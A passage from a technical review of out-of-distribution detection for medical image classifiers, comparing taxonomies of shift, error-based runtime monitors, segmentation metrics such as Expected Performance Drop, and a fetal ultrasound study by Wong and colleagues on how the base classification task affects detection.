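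Guha Roy and Ren also estimated the harm of different mistakes. They assigned a penalty of 1 to labelling a rare condition as a known one, 1 to confusing two known conditions, and 0.5 to withholding an answer on a known condition. On this scale, confusing two known conditions is as harmful as missing a rare one, but the semantic definition does not require a detector to catch it.

Detectors that combine images with text descriptions have not closed the gap. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.857 on two collections of skin images and 0.910 on bowel tissue. The underlying classifiers correctly labelled 73%, 88% and 98% of images from the known classes, respectively. Three datasets are weak evidence, but detection was better where the classifier was more accurate. This fits an observation by Humblot-Renaux and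 colleagues that detection depends heavily on how well a classifier separates the classes it knows. The chest X-ray results also fit this observation. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which the Mahalanobis distance detected new classes much less well on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs. The researchers attributed this to poorer separation between chest diseases.

A model can also respond to an unseen disease by trying to name it. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which models had to recognise six findings, including scoliosis and goitre, for which they had received no training labels. The organisers tested them on 505 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection and selected another 159 candidates from the American one, which three radiologists reviewed. A second paper, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, describes this task as substantially harder than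 the main one because a model has to handle new classes and a new source at once. If models become good at it, a clinic could add a disease to the classifier's list without retraining it, which would move the boundary between ID and OOD.

### Detecting the wrong body part or the wrong view

Unfamiliar anatomy is much easier to detect than unfamiliar disease. X-rays of other body parts sometimes reach chest classifiers because hospital staff mislabel files. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, found that without a detector, CheXnet, a widely used chest classifier, separated these images from chest X-rays no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance achieved an average AUROC of 0.982, and their own method achieved 0.999.

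Their method depends on a small change to the classification task. CheXnet has one output for each of 14 findings, so the correct answer for a healthy chest is "absent" for all 14. That is also correct for a knee, so these outputs cannot distinguish the two. Wollek and colleagues added a fifteenth output, "no finding", which should be high for a healthy chest. They also trained the network to keep all 15 outputs low for images that are not chest X-rays. An image counts as ID if at least one output exceeds its threshold. The method reached 0.913 on the X-rays of other body parts even when the only OOD training images were a few thousand everyday photographs.

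A wrong view is subtler than a wrong body part, but it is still easy to detect. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained a network to generate realistic frontal chest X-rays. For each new image, their method searches for the closest match the network can generate and flags the image if a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two. In the best of five settings, it distinguished lateral from frontal X-rays with 97.5% accuracy, missing one lateral image in twenty and raising no false alarms. Accuracy in the other four settings ranged from 82.5% to 94%. With lateral images as ID instead, the best accuracy was 92.5%.

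Simple edge detection, which learns nothing about anatomy, reached 83% on the lateral images. A side view changes the outline of the whole chest, whereas a small nodule changes only one spot on the X-ray. High accuracy on wrong views therefore gives little reason to expect a detector to find new diseases, although both count as unfamiliar anatomy or disease.

### Images that the taxonomies sort differently

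The published taxonomies classify a new disease the same way but differ on several other common cases. Where the researchers did not discuss a case, the table shows how their rules would classify it.

| Image | Sent to a classifier for | Correct label on the list? | Cao and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray with poor contrast | Chest X-rays | Yes | Incorrectly prepared | Covariate shift | Covariate-shifted ID |
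| Lateral chest X-ray | Frontal chest X-rays | Yes | Incorrectly prepared | Covariate shift | Covariate-shifted ID |
| T2-weighted brain MRI | T1-weighted brain MRI | Yes | Incorrectly prepared | Covariate shift | Covariate-shifted ID |
| Brain CT | T1-weighted brain MRI | Yes | Unrelated | Contextual shift | Near-OOD |
| Chest X-ray with a new disease | Chest X-rays | No | Unseen in training | Semantic shift | Near-OOD |
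| MRI of the heart | Brain MRI | No | Unrelated | Contextual shift | Far-OOD |

A lateral chest X-ray may be a good image sent to the wrong model, so "incorrectly prepared" is an odd description of it. In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues equate the whole "incorrectly prepared" category with covariate shift. That term fits a new view as long as the classifier's labels are diseases, and Cao and colleagues trained their second chest classifier to find the same ten conditions on lateral images. But a new view is also an anatomical shift, so someone who wants to count only unfamiliar anatomy or disease has to choose whether the criterion is unfamiliar anatomy or an unfamiliar label.

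How to categorize an off-plane fetal image, taken when the probe is slightly too high or tilted, also depends on the class definitions. If "brain" means any image that shows the fetal brain, an oblique slice through the head still has a correct label, so the shift is covariate. If "brain" means the standard plane used for measurements, none of the four plane labels is correct, so the shift is semantic. If the developers trained the classifier with a fifth class, "other", the same image is ID and "other" is the correct label.

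Hong and colleagues added contextual shift to cover cases like the brain CT. They compare two images of patients with lung opacity, a condition that a chest X-ray classifier has been trained to recognize. One is an X-ray with poor contrast and the other is a CT slice. The correct label for both is on the classifier's list, so the semantic definition does not distinguish between them. But the X-ray still shares many features with the training images, and the classifier may read it correctly, whereas the CT slice is not comparable with those images at all. They therefore count the change of modality (the type of imaging) as contextual shift, which they say a detector should reject "without any hesitation". What counts as contextual shift still depends on the training data. For a model trained on both CT and MRI scans of several organs, a CT scan of one of those organs is not a contextual shift.

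Gutbrod and colleagues accept the problem but not the extra category, because some shifts in their data, such as a change of species, do not clearly fit it. They keep the semantic taxonomy but count an image with a different context as near-OOD if the difference is large enough that classification is likely to be unreliable. They apply this exception to brain CT scans. These come from the same group of people as the MRI scans, so the diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition still apply. However, CT shows shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly than MRI and calcium deposits more clearly, and both matter for the diagnosis. The classifier may therefore extract features from a CT scan that do not correspond to those it learned from MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues made no such exception for T2-weighted MRI, although they also describe it as a change of modality.

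This distinction is sensible, but it is no longer based on the list of labels. To apply it, researchers have to predict how well the classifier will perform on a new kind of image. Yang, Zhou and Liu make a similar exception without explaining it. They describe their OOD images as coming from completely different classes, but the CT scans in their test show COVID-19, which their classifier recognises on X-rays.

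New classes can also be a matter of degree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) splits the features of everyday photographs into a semantic and a covariate part. For each part, it measures the distance from a test image to the nearest ID image:

D_sem(I) = min over ID images J of dist(I_sem, J_sem),

D_cov(I) = min over ID images J of dist(I_cov, J_cov).

Dividing each distance into eight levels gives 64 groups of test images instead of two, ID and OOD. The skin study also required a choice of cutoff, since a condition with 99 images counted as an outlier and one with 100 did not. Guha Roy and Ren acknowledge that the user can set this number. The semantic definition therefore needs a tolerance too.

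### When poor quality hides the finding

The semantic view assumes that the correct label stays valid when an image's appearance changes. Even if the label is still true of the patient, the image may no longer contain the evidence for it.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a small lung nodule. On sharp X-rays all 50 nodules are visible, so a chest that looks clear has no nodule. Then a clinic installs software that reduces noise so strongly that it smooths the nodules away. All 1,000 chests now look clear, and the probability that a clear-looking chest contains a nodule has risen from 0 to 5%. The list of labels is the same, but P(Y|X), the relation between image and label, has changed, and covariate shift requires it to stay the same. Under the definition Tamang and colleagues use, this change in image quality is a semantic shift.

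This is also dangerous because the smoothed X-rays may look like ordinary healthy chests. If they do, the classifier will report no nodule with high confidence, and a detector that examines one image at a time will have nothing to flag.

Poor quality is often easy to see, as when heavy smoke obscures the instruments in OpenMIBOOD's surgical videos. Gutbrod and colleagues count these frames as covariate-shifted ID. But they moved brain CT to near-OOD because the relevant signs are harder to see on it, and that reason applies at least as strongly to heavy smoke. Koch and colleagues instead treated retinal photographs as OOD when they were too poor to interpret.

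Defenders of the semantic view can reply that the correct label for such an image is "cannot be assessed". The classifier can learn to use this label if its list includes it. Otherwise, the image is OOD by their own definition. This reply works only if someone decides, for each task, how poor an image must be to get that label.

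## The view that the model's own errors should draw the line

Under both definitions so far, someone has to decide how much an image must change before it counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues argue that this decision is unnecessary. A runtime monitor rejects unsafe predictions while a system is in use. Because its purpose is to stop wrong answers, they say it should reject the images that the model gets wrong, wherever they come from. For the fetal plane classifier, the monitor should accept the grainy thorax image if the model names the plane correctly, and reject the ordinary-looking femur image that the model labels "abdomen".

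Let f(x) be the model's answer for an image x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model scope is the set of images on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

The ideal monitor accepts every image in the model scope and rejects all others:

m*_f(x) = 0 if x ∈ D_f, and 1 otherwise.

A second network trained on the same images will probably have a different scope, and so a different ideal monitor, but the ideal OOD detector would be the same for both because it depends only on the task and the training data.

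Guérin and colleagues also doubt that a distribution of images has a boundary. They cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never fall within the region spanned by the training images, because images have so many dimensions. Even ordinary test images then require extrapolation, and only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution (ID). Human judgment does not settle which other images are ID, because the images that people find difficult are not necessarily the ones that a network gets wrong. The boundary is clearer for new classes, but a photograph of a dog can be so overexposed that "dog" may no longer be the correct label. This example also counts against their own proposal, because the model scope is undefined for any image whose correct label is undefined.

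One unambiguous definition counts a set of images as OOD if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a fixed threshold. This definition could reveal a decline in the model's accuracy over time, but it applies to whole sets, so it can't determine which single image to reject.

### Where the two boundaries differ

A perfect OOD detector can still be a poor monitor. It rejects shifted images that the model would have classified correctly, which makes the system less available. It also accepts in-distribution images that the model misclassifies, which makes the system less safe. If only new classes count as OOD, the unnecessary rejections disappear, because the model cannot correctly classify an image from a class it was not trained on, but the detector still accepts the misclassified in-distribution images.

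Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make the same proposal to settle the dispute over shifted images. They show that the two rival positions are special cases of it, both of which assume a classifier that is always right on familiar images. Rejecting every shifted image is correct if that classifier is always wrong on shifted images, and accepting every one, as in full-spectrum evaluation, is correct if it is always right on them. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, so a monitor should accept more shifted images as the classifier becomes more robust.

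In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested softmax confidence on misclassified images and OOD images as separate tasks. Progress on one task does not guarantee progress on the other. *ImageNet-OOD* tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures and found that the newer detectors had scored better on earlier benchmarks only by ignoring misclassified ID images. An OOD benchmark rewards a detector for giving the femur labelled "abdomen" a low uncertainty score, because the image is familiar, even though a detector meant to stop wrong answers should flag it.

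### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the difference matters, using small photographs of everyday objects and house numbers from three standard collections. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, images altered slightly to make a network fail. They tested two network architectures on each of the 27 pairings, for 54 tests in total.

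They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting every image from the OOD sets and accepting every ID image. Recall here is the share of the model's errors that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are errors. For new classes, precision is 1 by definition, but the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of those tests the detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. Recall was generally worse for the altered images and the attacks, and precision was also considerably lower because the networks still classified many of those images correctly.

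The brightness figures given earlier show how this happens. Given 100 original photographs and 100 strongly brightened ones, the network labels 94 of the originals and 55 of the brightened images correctly, making 51 errors in total. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images and so catches 45 of the errors, a recall of 88%. But the network had labelled 55 of those 100 rejected images correctly.

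Recall also depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 fetal images show the cervix, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the other 950, or about 48. A perfect detector of new classes would catch only about half of the errors. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, the same detector and classifier would reach a recall of 95%. Benchmarks with many OOD images can therefore make a detector look safer than it would be in a clinic that rarely receives such images.

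Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 tests. The results depended on whether the target was OOD images or errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It was clearly the most cautious monitor when the target was errors, but not when the target was OOD images. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each test, which a clinic could not do for new images.

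Averly and Chao found on ImageNet that the best detection method depended on whether the target was images from new classes, misclassified shifted images or misclassified familiar images. The largest softmax probability worked well for detecting both kinds of misclassified image, often better than more advanced methods. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that output-based scores measure uncertainty between known labels, not unfamiliarity. They found that ImageNet photographs with several valid labels received unusually high uncertainty scores despite being in-distribution. If the aim is to catch errors, flagging an ambiguous photograph may be reasonable.

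But Li and colleagues also found that output-based scores accepted an average of more than 60% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. An image of a new class still counts as an error under this definition, so adopting the definition does not make such images easier to detect.

Whether a monitor targets OOD images or the model's errors affects how to build it. One of the networks in Guérin and colleagues' experiment misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat those images as normal, but an error monitor should not. Leaving misclassified training images out when drawing the boxes raised the average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

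### Measuring the loss of performance in medical scans

In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as a tumour instead of naming the image. Its answer can be partly right, and a scan of unfamiliar anatomy can still have a correct answer, which is an empty outline. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, therefore replace the ID or OOD label with the loss of performance on each scan. Their measure, Expected Performance Drop (EPD), works as follows:

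1. Score the model's outlines on familiar test scans and take the average, S₀. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
2. Set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the familiar scans.
3. Apply the detector to shifted scans. For each accepted scan, record how far its score S(x,y) falls below S₀. For each rejected scan, record 0.
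4. Average these numbers over all the shifted scans.

As a formula,

EPD = E[(S₀ − S(x,y)) · 1(x accepted)],

where y is the expert's outline, the average runs over the shifted scans, and the last factor is 1 for an accepted scan and 0 for a rejected one. Lower values are better. A detector can achieve a low EPD by rejecting the scans that the model outlines badly, and a developer can achieve it by making the model more robust.

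Vasiliuk and colleagues applied the measure to 11 shifts. Five affected a model that outlines lung nodules on CT, including a change of scanner, patients with COVID-19 and scans of the head. The other six affected a model that outlines vestibular schwannoma (a tumour of the hearing and balance nerve) on MRI. The table gives the averages.

| Method | AUROC, CT | EPD, CT | AUROC, MRI | EPD, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
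| No rejection | – | 0.38 | – | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Ensemble | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Singular values of features | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Histogram of image intensities | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| MOOD-1 (a competition winner) | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

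On MRI, entropy had the worst AUROC and the best EPD. It accepted most scans from the new groups of patients, on which the model often worked well. Its EPD was negative, which means that the accepted scans scored better on average than familiar scans. Generalized ODIN had a high AUROC on MRI but a slightly worse EPD than using no detector. This reversal did not occur on CT, where entropy was the worst detector on both measures and the intensity histogram was among the best on both.

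EPD corrects only one of the two mismatches that Guérin and colleagues describe. Suppose S₀ is 0.90 and the model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.10 on four shifted scans. If no scans are rejected, the EPD is 0.33. A detector that rejects only the two bad outlines gets 0.005, and one that rejects all four gets a perfect 0. The measure penalises missed errors but hardly ever penalises the rejection of good outlines on shifted scans. The 95% rule prevents a detector from rejecting everything, but it counts only familiar scans. The intensity histogram can therefore score 0.00 on MRI by rejecting almost every shifted scan, including those the model would have outlined well.

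Vasiliuk and colleagues also retrained the CT model on scans with added noise, missing slices and altered contrast, and counted false detections instead of measuring overlap. The original model made about 1.5 more false detections per shifted scan than per familiar scan. The retrained model, with no out-of-distribution detector, made 7 fewer per shifted scan than the original had made per familiar scan. Every detector they added made this figure worse, partly because a rejected scan counts as a difference of 0 and so loses the improvement. A model that outlined nothing would also make no false detections, so judging the retrained model also requires knowing the share of real nodules it finds.

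Some researchers keep the boundary sharp by setting it at a fixed level of performance. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a Dice coefficient of 0.95 for most of its models. One model exceeded 0.95 on only one image, so the researchers lowered its threshold to 0.80. Defining the boundary by a model's errors therefore also requires choosing how much error to tolerate, unless the answer is either right or wrong, as with the name of a fetal plane.

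### Catching errors with the model's own features

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin and two co-authors from the 2022 paper, revise the original proposal. They still judge every monitor by the errors it stops, but no longer treat OOD detection as merely a substitute for error detection. They reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input, and class those that use the model's features or outputs as out-of-model-scope monitors. Under this division, most of what the literature calls OOD detection is out-of-model-scope monitoring.

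Their experiment used a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. An out-of-model-scope monitor, based on boxes around the network's features, caught errors on 4.0% of the images and rejected another 6.6% on which the network was correct. An OOD monitor based on simple properties such as brightness and saturation caught errors on 4.1% but rejected 15.0% on which the network was correct. With a third monitor added, which checks whether the aircraft is within the planned approach, the combined system caught errors on 9.7% of the images but rejected 31.1% despite correct answers. The researchers consider that rate of false rejections too high for safety-critical use.

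The results changed when they degraded the images. With the strongest noise, the network erred on 81.6% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 4.7%. The OOD monitor caught all the errors, because it rejected every image. With moderate fog, the OOD monitor caught errors on 19.9% of images, compared with 5.7% for the out-of-model-scope monitor, but it also rejected 58.7% that the network had classified correctly.

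The team tested only one simple monitor of each kind, so these numbers may not hold for better ones. The results do show that a monitor can target the model's errors without relying on the model's own features to find them. Degradation can corrupt those features along with the answer, so Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unusual inputs first.

### When nobody knows the right answer

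Defining out-of-distribution images by the model's errors requires knowing the correct answer for each image. Guérin and colleagues reply that researchers already have labelled test sets, so they can easily compute which images a model gets wrong. This is a good reply for tests before release. Once the model is in use, a monitor can produce scores without labels, but a clinic needs labels to find out whether the monitor catches errors on a new scanner. Those labels can take years to arrive, as in the British mammography study. Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical", because determining it would require the correct answer for every possible image.

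Indirect estimates can fill part of the gap. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes using prior knowledge of how often each class should occur to estimate performance without labels. If a fetal clinic knows roughly how often each plane appears, a sudden excess of "abdomen" answers suggests that the classifier is making errors, but doesn't show which images it got wrong. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) tests whether the distance between collections of medical images indicates which of two new collections will lower a model's performance more. But researchers still need labelled images to check these estimates, so proponents can answer the objection only where the labelled images resemble those in the clinic.

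The boundary also moves whenever developers update the model. An image outside the old model's scope may be inside the new one's, and the monitor's measured performance no longer applies. Proponents can reply that they intend the boundary to follow the model. Developers can recompute the errors by running the new model on the stored labelled images, without collecting new labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes retraining the model, retraining its detector and revising the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) together. The boundary may also not move far. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, two related models each had 14 images below the threshold, and 13 images were below it for both of them and for a third model.

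### Right answers that the clinic should not use

A harder objection is that a model can be right by accident. If a chest classifier outputs "absent" for every finding on a knee X-ray, it is correct, so the knee X-ray counts as within the model scope even though it doesn't show a chest. Similarly, if a classifier trained on brain MRI outputs "normal cognition" for every brain CT scan, and 70% of the patients have normal cognition, then 70% of the scans count as safe. Measuring accuracy on the whole set of CT scans would reveal the problem, but applying the definition to one image at a time does not.

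*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) adds conditions so that a single model's lucky guess does not make an image ID. A correct answer must exist, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty must be reliable, and models retrained with different random starting points or designs must give similar answers. These conditions also make the boundary less sensitive to updates. However, Valentin warns that similar models can agree and still be wrong. Retrained chest classifiers, for example, would presumably all answer "absent" for the knee.

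Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, redefine "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the network's internal representation of an image lacks the features it needs for the task, whether or not its answer is right. Their network locates the corners of a runway. They split its features into 512 components and looked for those that were active at similar rates in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. These components tended to respond to runway edges and markings rather than image style. A detector that checked 34 components, most of them of this kind, distinguished images with a runway from images without its corners with an AUROC of 0.96.

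This would be a sensible way to exclude the knee, but it abandons the definition based on the model's errors. The test also covered only images on which the task was impossible, not ordinary runway images that the network misreads. Proponents of the original definition still need a further condition of this sort to deal with the lucky guess.

Sometimes a monitor should withhold an answer even when the answer is well founded. Suppose a manufacturer has validated a chest classifier only for adults and has told hospitals not to use it for children. The classifier may read a child's X-ray correctly and for the right reasons, but the hospital still has to withhold the answer. Under the 2022 definition, withholding it is a mistake. Dario and colleagues avoid this by excluding such images from the model scope, because nobody should give them to the model. They assign the check to a separate monitor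 that runs before the model and follows rules set by the system's designers, not rules derived from a record of the model's errors.

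## The fetal ultrasound experiment with four classification tasks

Building an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on the primary classifier is a natural choice if the detector is meant to catch that classifier's errors. The choice is less obvious if the detector is meant to detect images from a new scanner, because a network can learn to classify fetal planes without learning much about scanners. Wong and colleagues tested this choice in a study presented at MICCAI 2025, a conference on medical image computing. They trained networks on the same images for different classification tasks and compared how well the resulting detectors recognised several kinds of OOD image.

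They start from the view that "being OOD is a natural property of the data itself", whereas an uncertainty score depends on how a particular classifier responds to the data. If so, the detector need not come from the primary classifier, and a network not trained to classify ultrasound planes might do better. Guérin and colleagues, who define OOD by each model's errors, would reject the premise. The experiment is useful under both definitions because it tests how well the detectors distinguish collections of images and how well they prevent wrong plane labels.

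### Four tasks on the same images

The training images come from SONAI, a private collection from a Danish project. Each image shows the fetal abdomen, brain, femur or thorax, and has a DICOM header, the information that hospital systems store with a medical image. The team took the labels for three further tasks from these headers, so it could label the same 8,963 images in four ways.

| Base task | Classes, with number of images |
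|---|---|
| Anatomical plane | Abdomen 1,947; brain 3,059; femur 1,832; thorax 2,125 |
| Scanner model (all GE Voluson) | S 3,723; V830 2,282; E10 2,958 |
| DICOM image type | Single-region B-mode 6,786; multi-region B-mode 1,964; colour Doppler 213 |
| Mother's body mass index (BMI) | Underweight (up to 18) 2,452; normal (19–24) 2,260; overweight (25–29) 2,230; obese (30 or more) 2,021 |

B-mode is the ordinary greyscale ultrasound image, and colour Doppler adds colours that show blood flow. BMI matters because the sound passes through the mother's tissue, which affects how clear the image is. The underweight group makes up 27% of the images, which is surprisingly high for pregnant women in Denmark, and the team does not explain why.

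Of the four tasks, only naming the plane is useful to the clinic. The image header already identifies the scanner, for example, so the clinic doesn't need a network for that. The other three tasks serve to give a network different features, from which a detector can compute its uncertainty score. They add little work, since the labels already exist and the detector needs only the image once it is in use.

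The tasks differ in difficulty. Always predicting "single-region B-mode" would be correct for 76% of the images, and always predicting "underweight" for 27%.

### Eight uncertainty scores

For each task, Wong and colleagues trained networks with eight methods of scoring uncertainty:

- Baseline: the entropy of the softmax probabilities.
- Temperature scaling: the same entropy, after an adjustment that brings the network's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.
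- Loss prediction: an extra output that estimates the classifier's loss on the image.
- Correctness prediction: an extra output that estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.
- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ): one minus the estimated density of training images around the feature vector, with a penalty during training that discourages abrupt changes in the features.
- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU): a similar density score, with a constraint on the network's weights instead of the penalty.
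- Monte Carlo dropout: the entropy of the network's repeated predictions.
- Ensemble: the entropy of predictions from several output heads, which share one network but start from different random values.

None of these methods needs example OOD images during training. The team trained each combination of task and method from five random starting points, for a total of 160 models (4 tasks × 8 methods × 5 starting points). All use ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network.

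Two hypothetical images show how the base task can change whether an image is judged out-of-distribution. The first is a thorax from an unknown scanner. The plane classifier correctly favors thorax, giving it 97% and each other plane 1%, for an entropy of about 0.17. The scanner classifier gives its three machines 40, 35 and 25%, for an entropy of about 1.08. The second image is a femur from a familiar scanner. The plane classifier wrongly favors abdomen, giving it 45%, femur 40%, and the other two planes 10% and 5%, for an entropy of about 1.11. The scanner classifier gives 98% to one machine, for an entropy of about 0.11.

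With a threshold of 0.5, the scanner-based detector flags the thorax and passes the femur, and the plane-based detector does the reverse. The scanner-based detector is right in both cases if a new scanner makes an image OOD, but the plane-based detector is if the aim is to stop wrong plane labels.

### Two kinds of shift

The SONAI test images of the four planes served as the in-distribution (ID) set. For image-quality shift, the team used two public collections that show the same planes. BCNatal, the Spanish collection of Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues, has 6,561 images of the four planes from scanners broadly similar to SONAI's. The African collection of Sendra-Balcells and colleagues has 450 lower-quality images, mostly from less advanced machines.

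The images for anatomical shift show none of the four planes. Those in SONAI (Other) come from the training source, and those in BCNatal (Other) come from Spain.

Before testing any detector, the researchers checked whether the changes in image quality affected the plane classifiers. For all eight methods, accuracy fell from SONAI to BCNatal and again from BCNatal to the African images. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues had found a similar pattern in earlier work. When trained on more than 500 Spanish images, their plane classifier achieved an average area under the curve above 0.95 in Denmark, but its results in the five African countries were inconsistent. After they retrained its last layers with a few local images, it found an average of 92% of the images of each plane in those countries.

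### Which task detects which shift

Wong and colleagues publish their results as charts without the underlying values, so the directions are clear but the exact sizes are not.

| Test set | How it differs from the training images | Best base task for detection | Best base task for abstained prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCNatal | Hospital, patients, scanners | Scanner | Plane |
| African | Hospitals, patients, scanners, image quality | Scanner | Plane |
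| SONAI (Other) | Anatomy | Plane, by far | Not tested |
| BCNatal (Other) | Anatomy, hospital, patients, scanners | Scanner, with plane close behind | Not tested |

Scanner classifiers detected image-quality shift best, with a significantly higher AUROC than classifiers for the other three tasks on both collections and for almost every method. The plane classifiers, which a developer would normally use, were almost never the best. The African images were also easier to detect than the BCNatal images, as expected from their larger difference in quality.

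The order changed on SONAI (Other), where plane classifiers were by far the best. The team thinks both results arose because classifying scanners rewards attention to texture and noise, while classifying planes rewards attention to broad anatomical differences.

BCNatal (Other) fits this account less well, because scanner classifiers performed slightly better on it. Wong and colleagues suggest that some of these images came from different probes or acquisition protocols, which would leave traces that a scanner classifier can detect. This is plausible, since Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues report that their hospitals used a vaginal probe to image the cervix and an abdominal probe otherwise. However, the Spanish collection puts the cervix in its own class, separate from "other", and Wong and colleagues do not specify whether BCNatal (Other) includes it.

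A simpler explanation is that scanner classifiers could separate BCNatal (Other) from SONAI whatever anatomy the images showed, even without special probes. BCNatal (Other) comes from the same hospitals as the BCNatal images of the four planes, which scanner classifiers had already separated from SONAI better than classifiers trained on any other task. If so, BCNatal (Other) mixes both shifts, and SONAI (Other) is the only fairly clean test of anatomical shift. The team writes in the discussion that plane classifiers performed best for "most anatomical shifts", but they did so in only one of the two anatomical tests.

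### Which task prevents wrong labels

The team then used the scores for abstained prediction and compared the areas under the accuracy-coverage curves (AUAC). The plane classifier labelled the images, and a detector based on one of the four tasks determined which labels to withhold first.

On both BCNatal and the African images, scores from plane classifiers generally gave a higher AUAC than scores from scanner classifiers. Wong and colleagues had expected the best OOD detectors to have the highest AUAC too, but the best task for recognising that an image came from elsewhere was not the best for deciding whether to trust its label. Their explanation is that a classifier does not necessarily fail on images from a different dataset. They conclude that developers should choose the measure of success according to the intended use.

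AUAC rises with the accuracy of the classifier, but this does not bias the comparison between tasks, because the plane classifiers provided the labels in every case and only the source of the score changed. Comparisons between the eight methods are less reliable because each method has its own plane classifiers, which may differ in accuracy.

However, the design puts the scanner classifiers at a disadvantage. The team calculated AUAC separately for BCNatal and for the African images, so every image in each test came from outside SONAI. A detector that perfectly recognised images from outside SONAI would flag all of them, which doesn't help in deciding which to flag first.

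For example, a plane classifier might be right on 95% of familiar images and 75% of African ones, and a detector might always score African images higher but otherwise order images at random. On the African images alone, accuracy would stay at about 75% however many the classifier refused, and the AUAC would be 0.75, the same as for random refusals. In a stream with equal numbers of familiar and African images, refusing the half with the highest scores would leave only familiar images and raise accuracy from 85% to 95%. The AUAC would be about 0.92, compared with 0.85 for random refusals.

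So the experiment shows that plane classifiers are better at finding errors among images that are all shifted, but not how the two would compare in a clinic that receives familiar and shifted images together. It also did not test abstention on either set of unfamiliar planes. All four plane labels are wrong for those images, so a detector that recognises unfamiliar anatomy would prevent errors directly. Plane classifiers would probably have done well in such a test, since they were by far the best at recognising SONAI (Other).

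### An earlier benchmark and the reviewers' objections

MICCAI publishes the reviews of the papers it accepts. On a scale from 1 to 6, two reviewers gave the paper by Wong and colleagues a 3 (weak reject) and one gave it a 5 (accept).

One of the sceptical reviewers considered the paper's organisation and main findings very similar to those of a benchmark that Mucsányi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, but said the paper used fewer methods and smaller datasets. The benchmark used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to compare 19 uncertainty methods on 13 tasks. These tasks are uses of an uncertainty score, such as detecting OOD images or predicting errors, not the classification tasks that the networks learned.

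To test OOD detection, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with moderately corrupted ones, on which the classifier's accuracy fell by 27%. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups best, and DDU separated them worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. But the Mahalanobis distance could not identify which ordinary photographs the classifier would get wrong. It was the only method whose AUAC for abstained prediction on those photographs did not exceed 0.91. Across all the methods, AUROC for OOD detection was the measure that correlated least with the others.

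The Mahalanobis distance's win is not very secure, because it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared on slightly stronger ones. But the broader point, that the best OOD detector isn't necessarily the best for abstained prediction, had already appeared in 2024.

In their reply, Wong and colleagues argue that they used the earlier framework to ask a new question: how the choice of classification task affects OOD detection. They are right, because the 2024 benchmark never trained networks on different labels for the same images. Their claim that the earlier work lacked their finding about abstained prediction is harder to accept. They added evidence that performance on the two goals can diverge when the method stays the same and only the base task changes, and that this happens on medical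 images.

As for the smaller scale, they point to a warning by Mucsányi and colleagues. On nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had little relation to their ranking on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.5 or less). If results do not carry over from one photograph collection to another, nobody should assume that they carry over to ultrasound. For the same reason, the fetal results may not carry over to chest X-rays or pathology slides.

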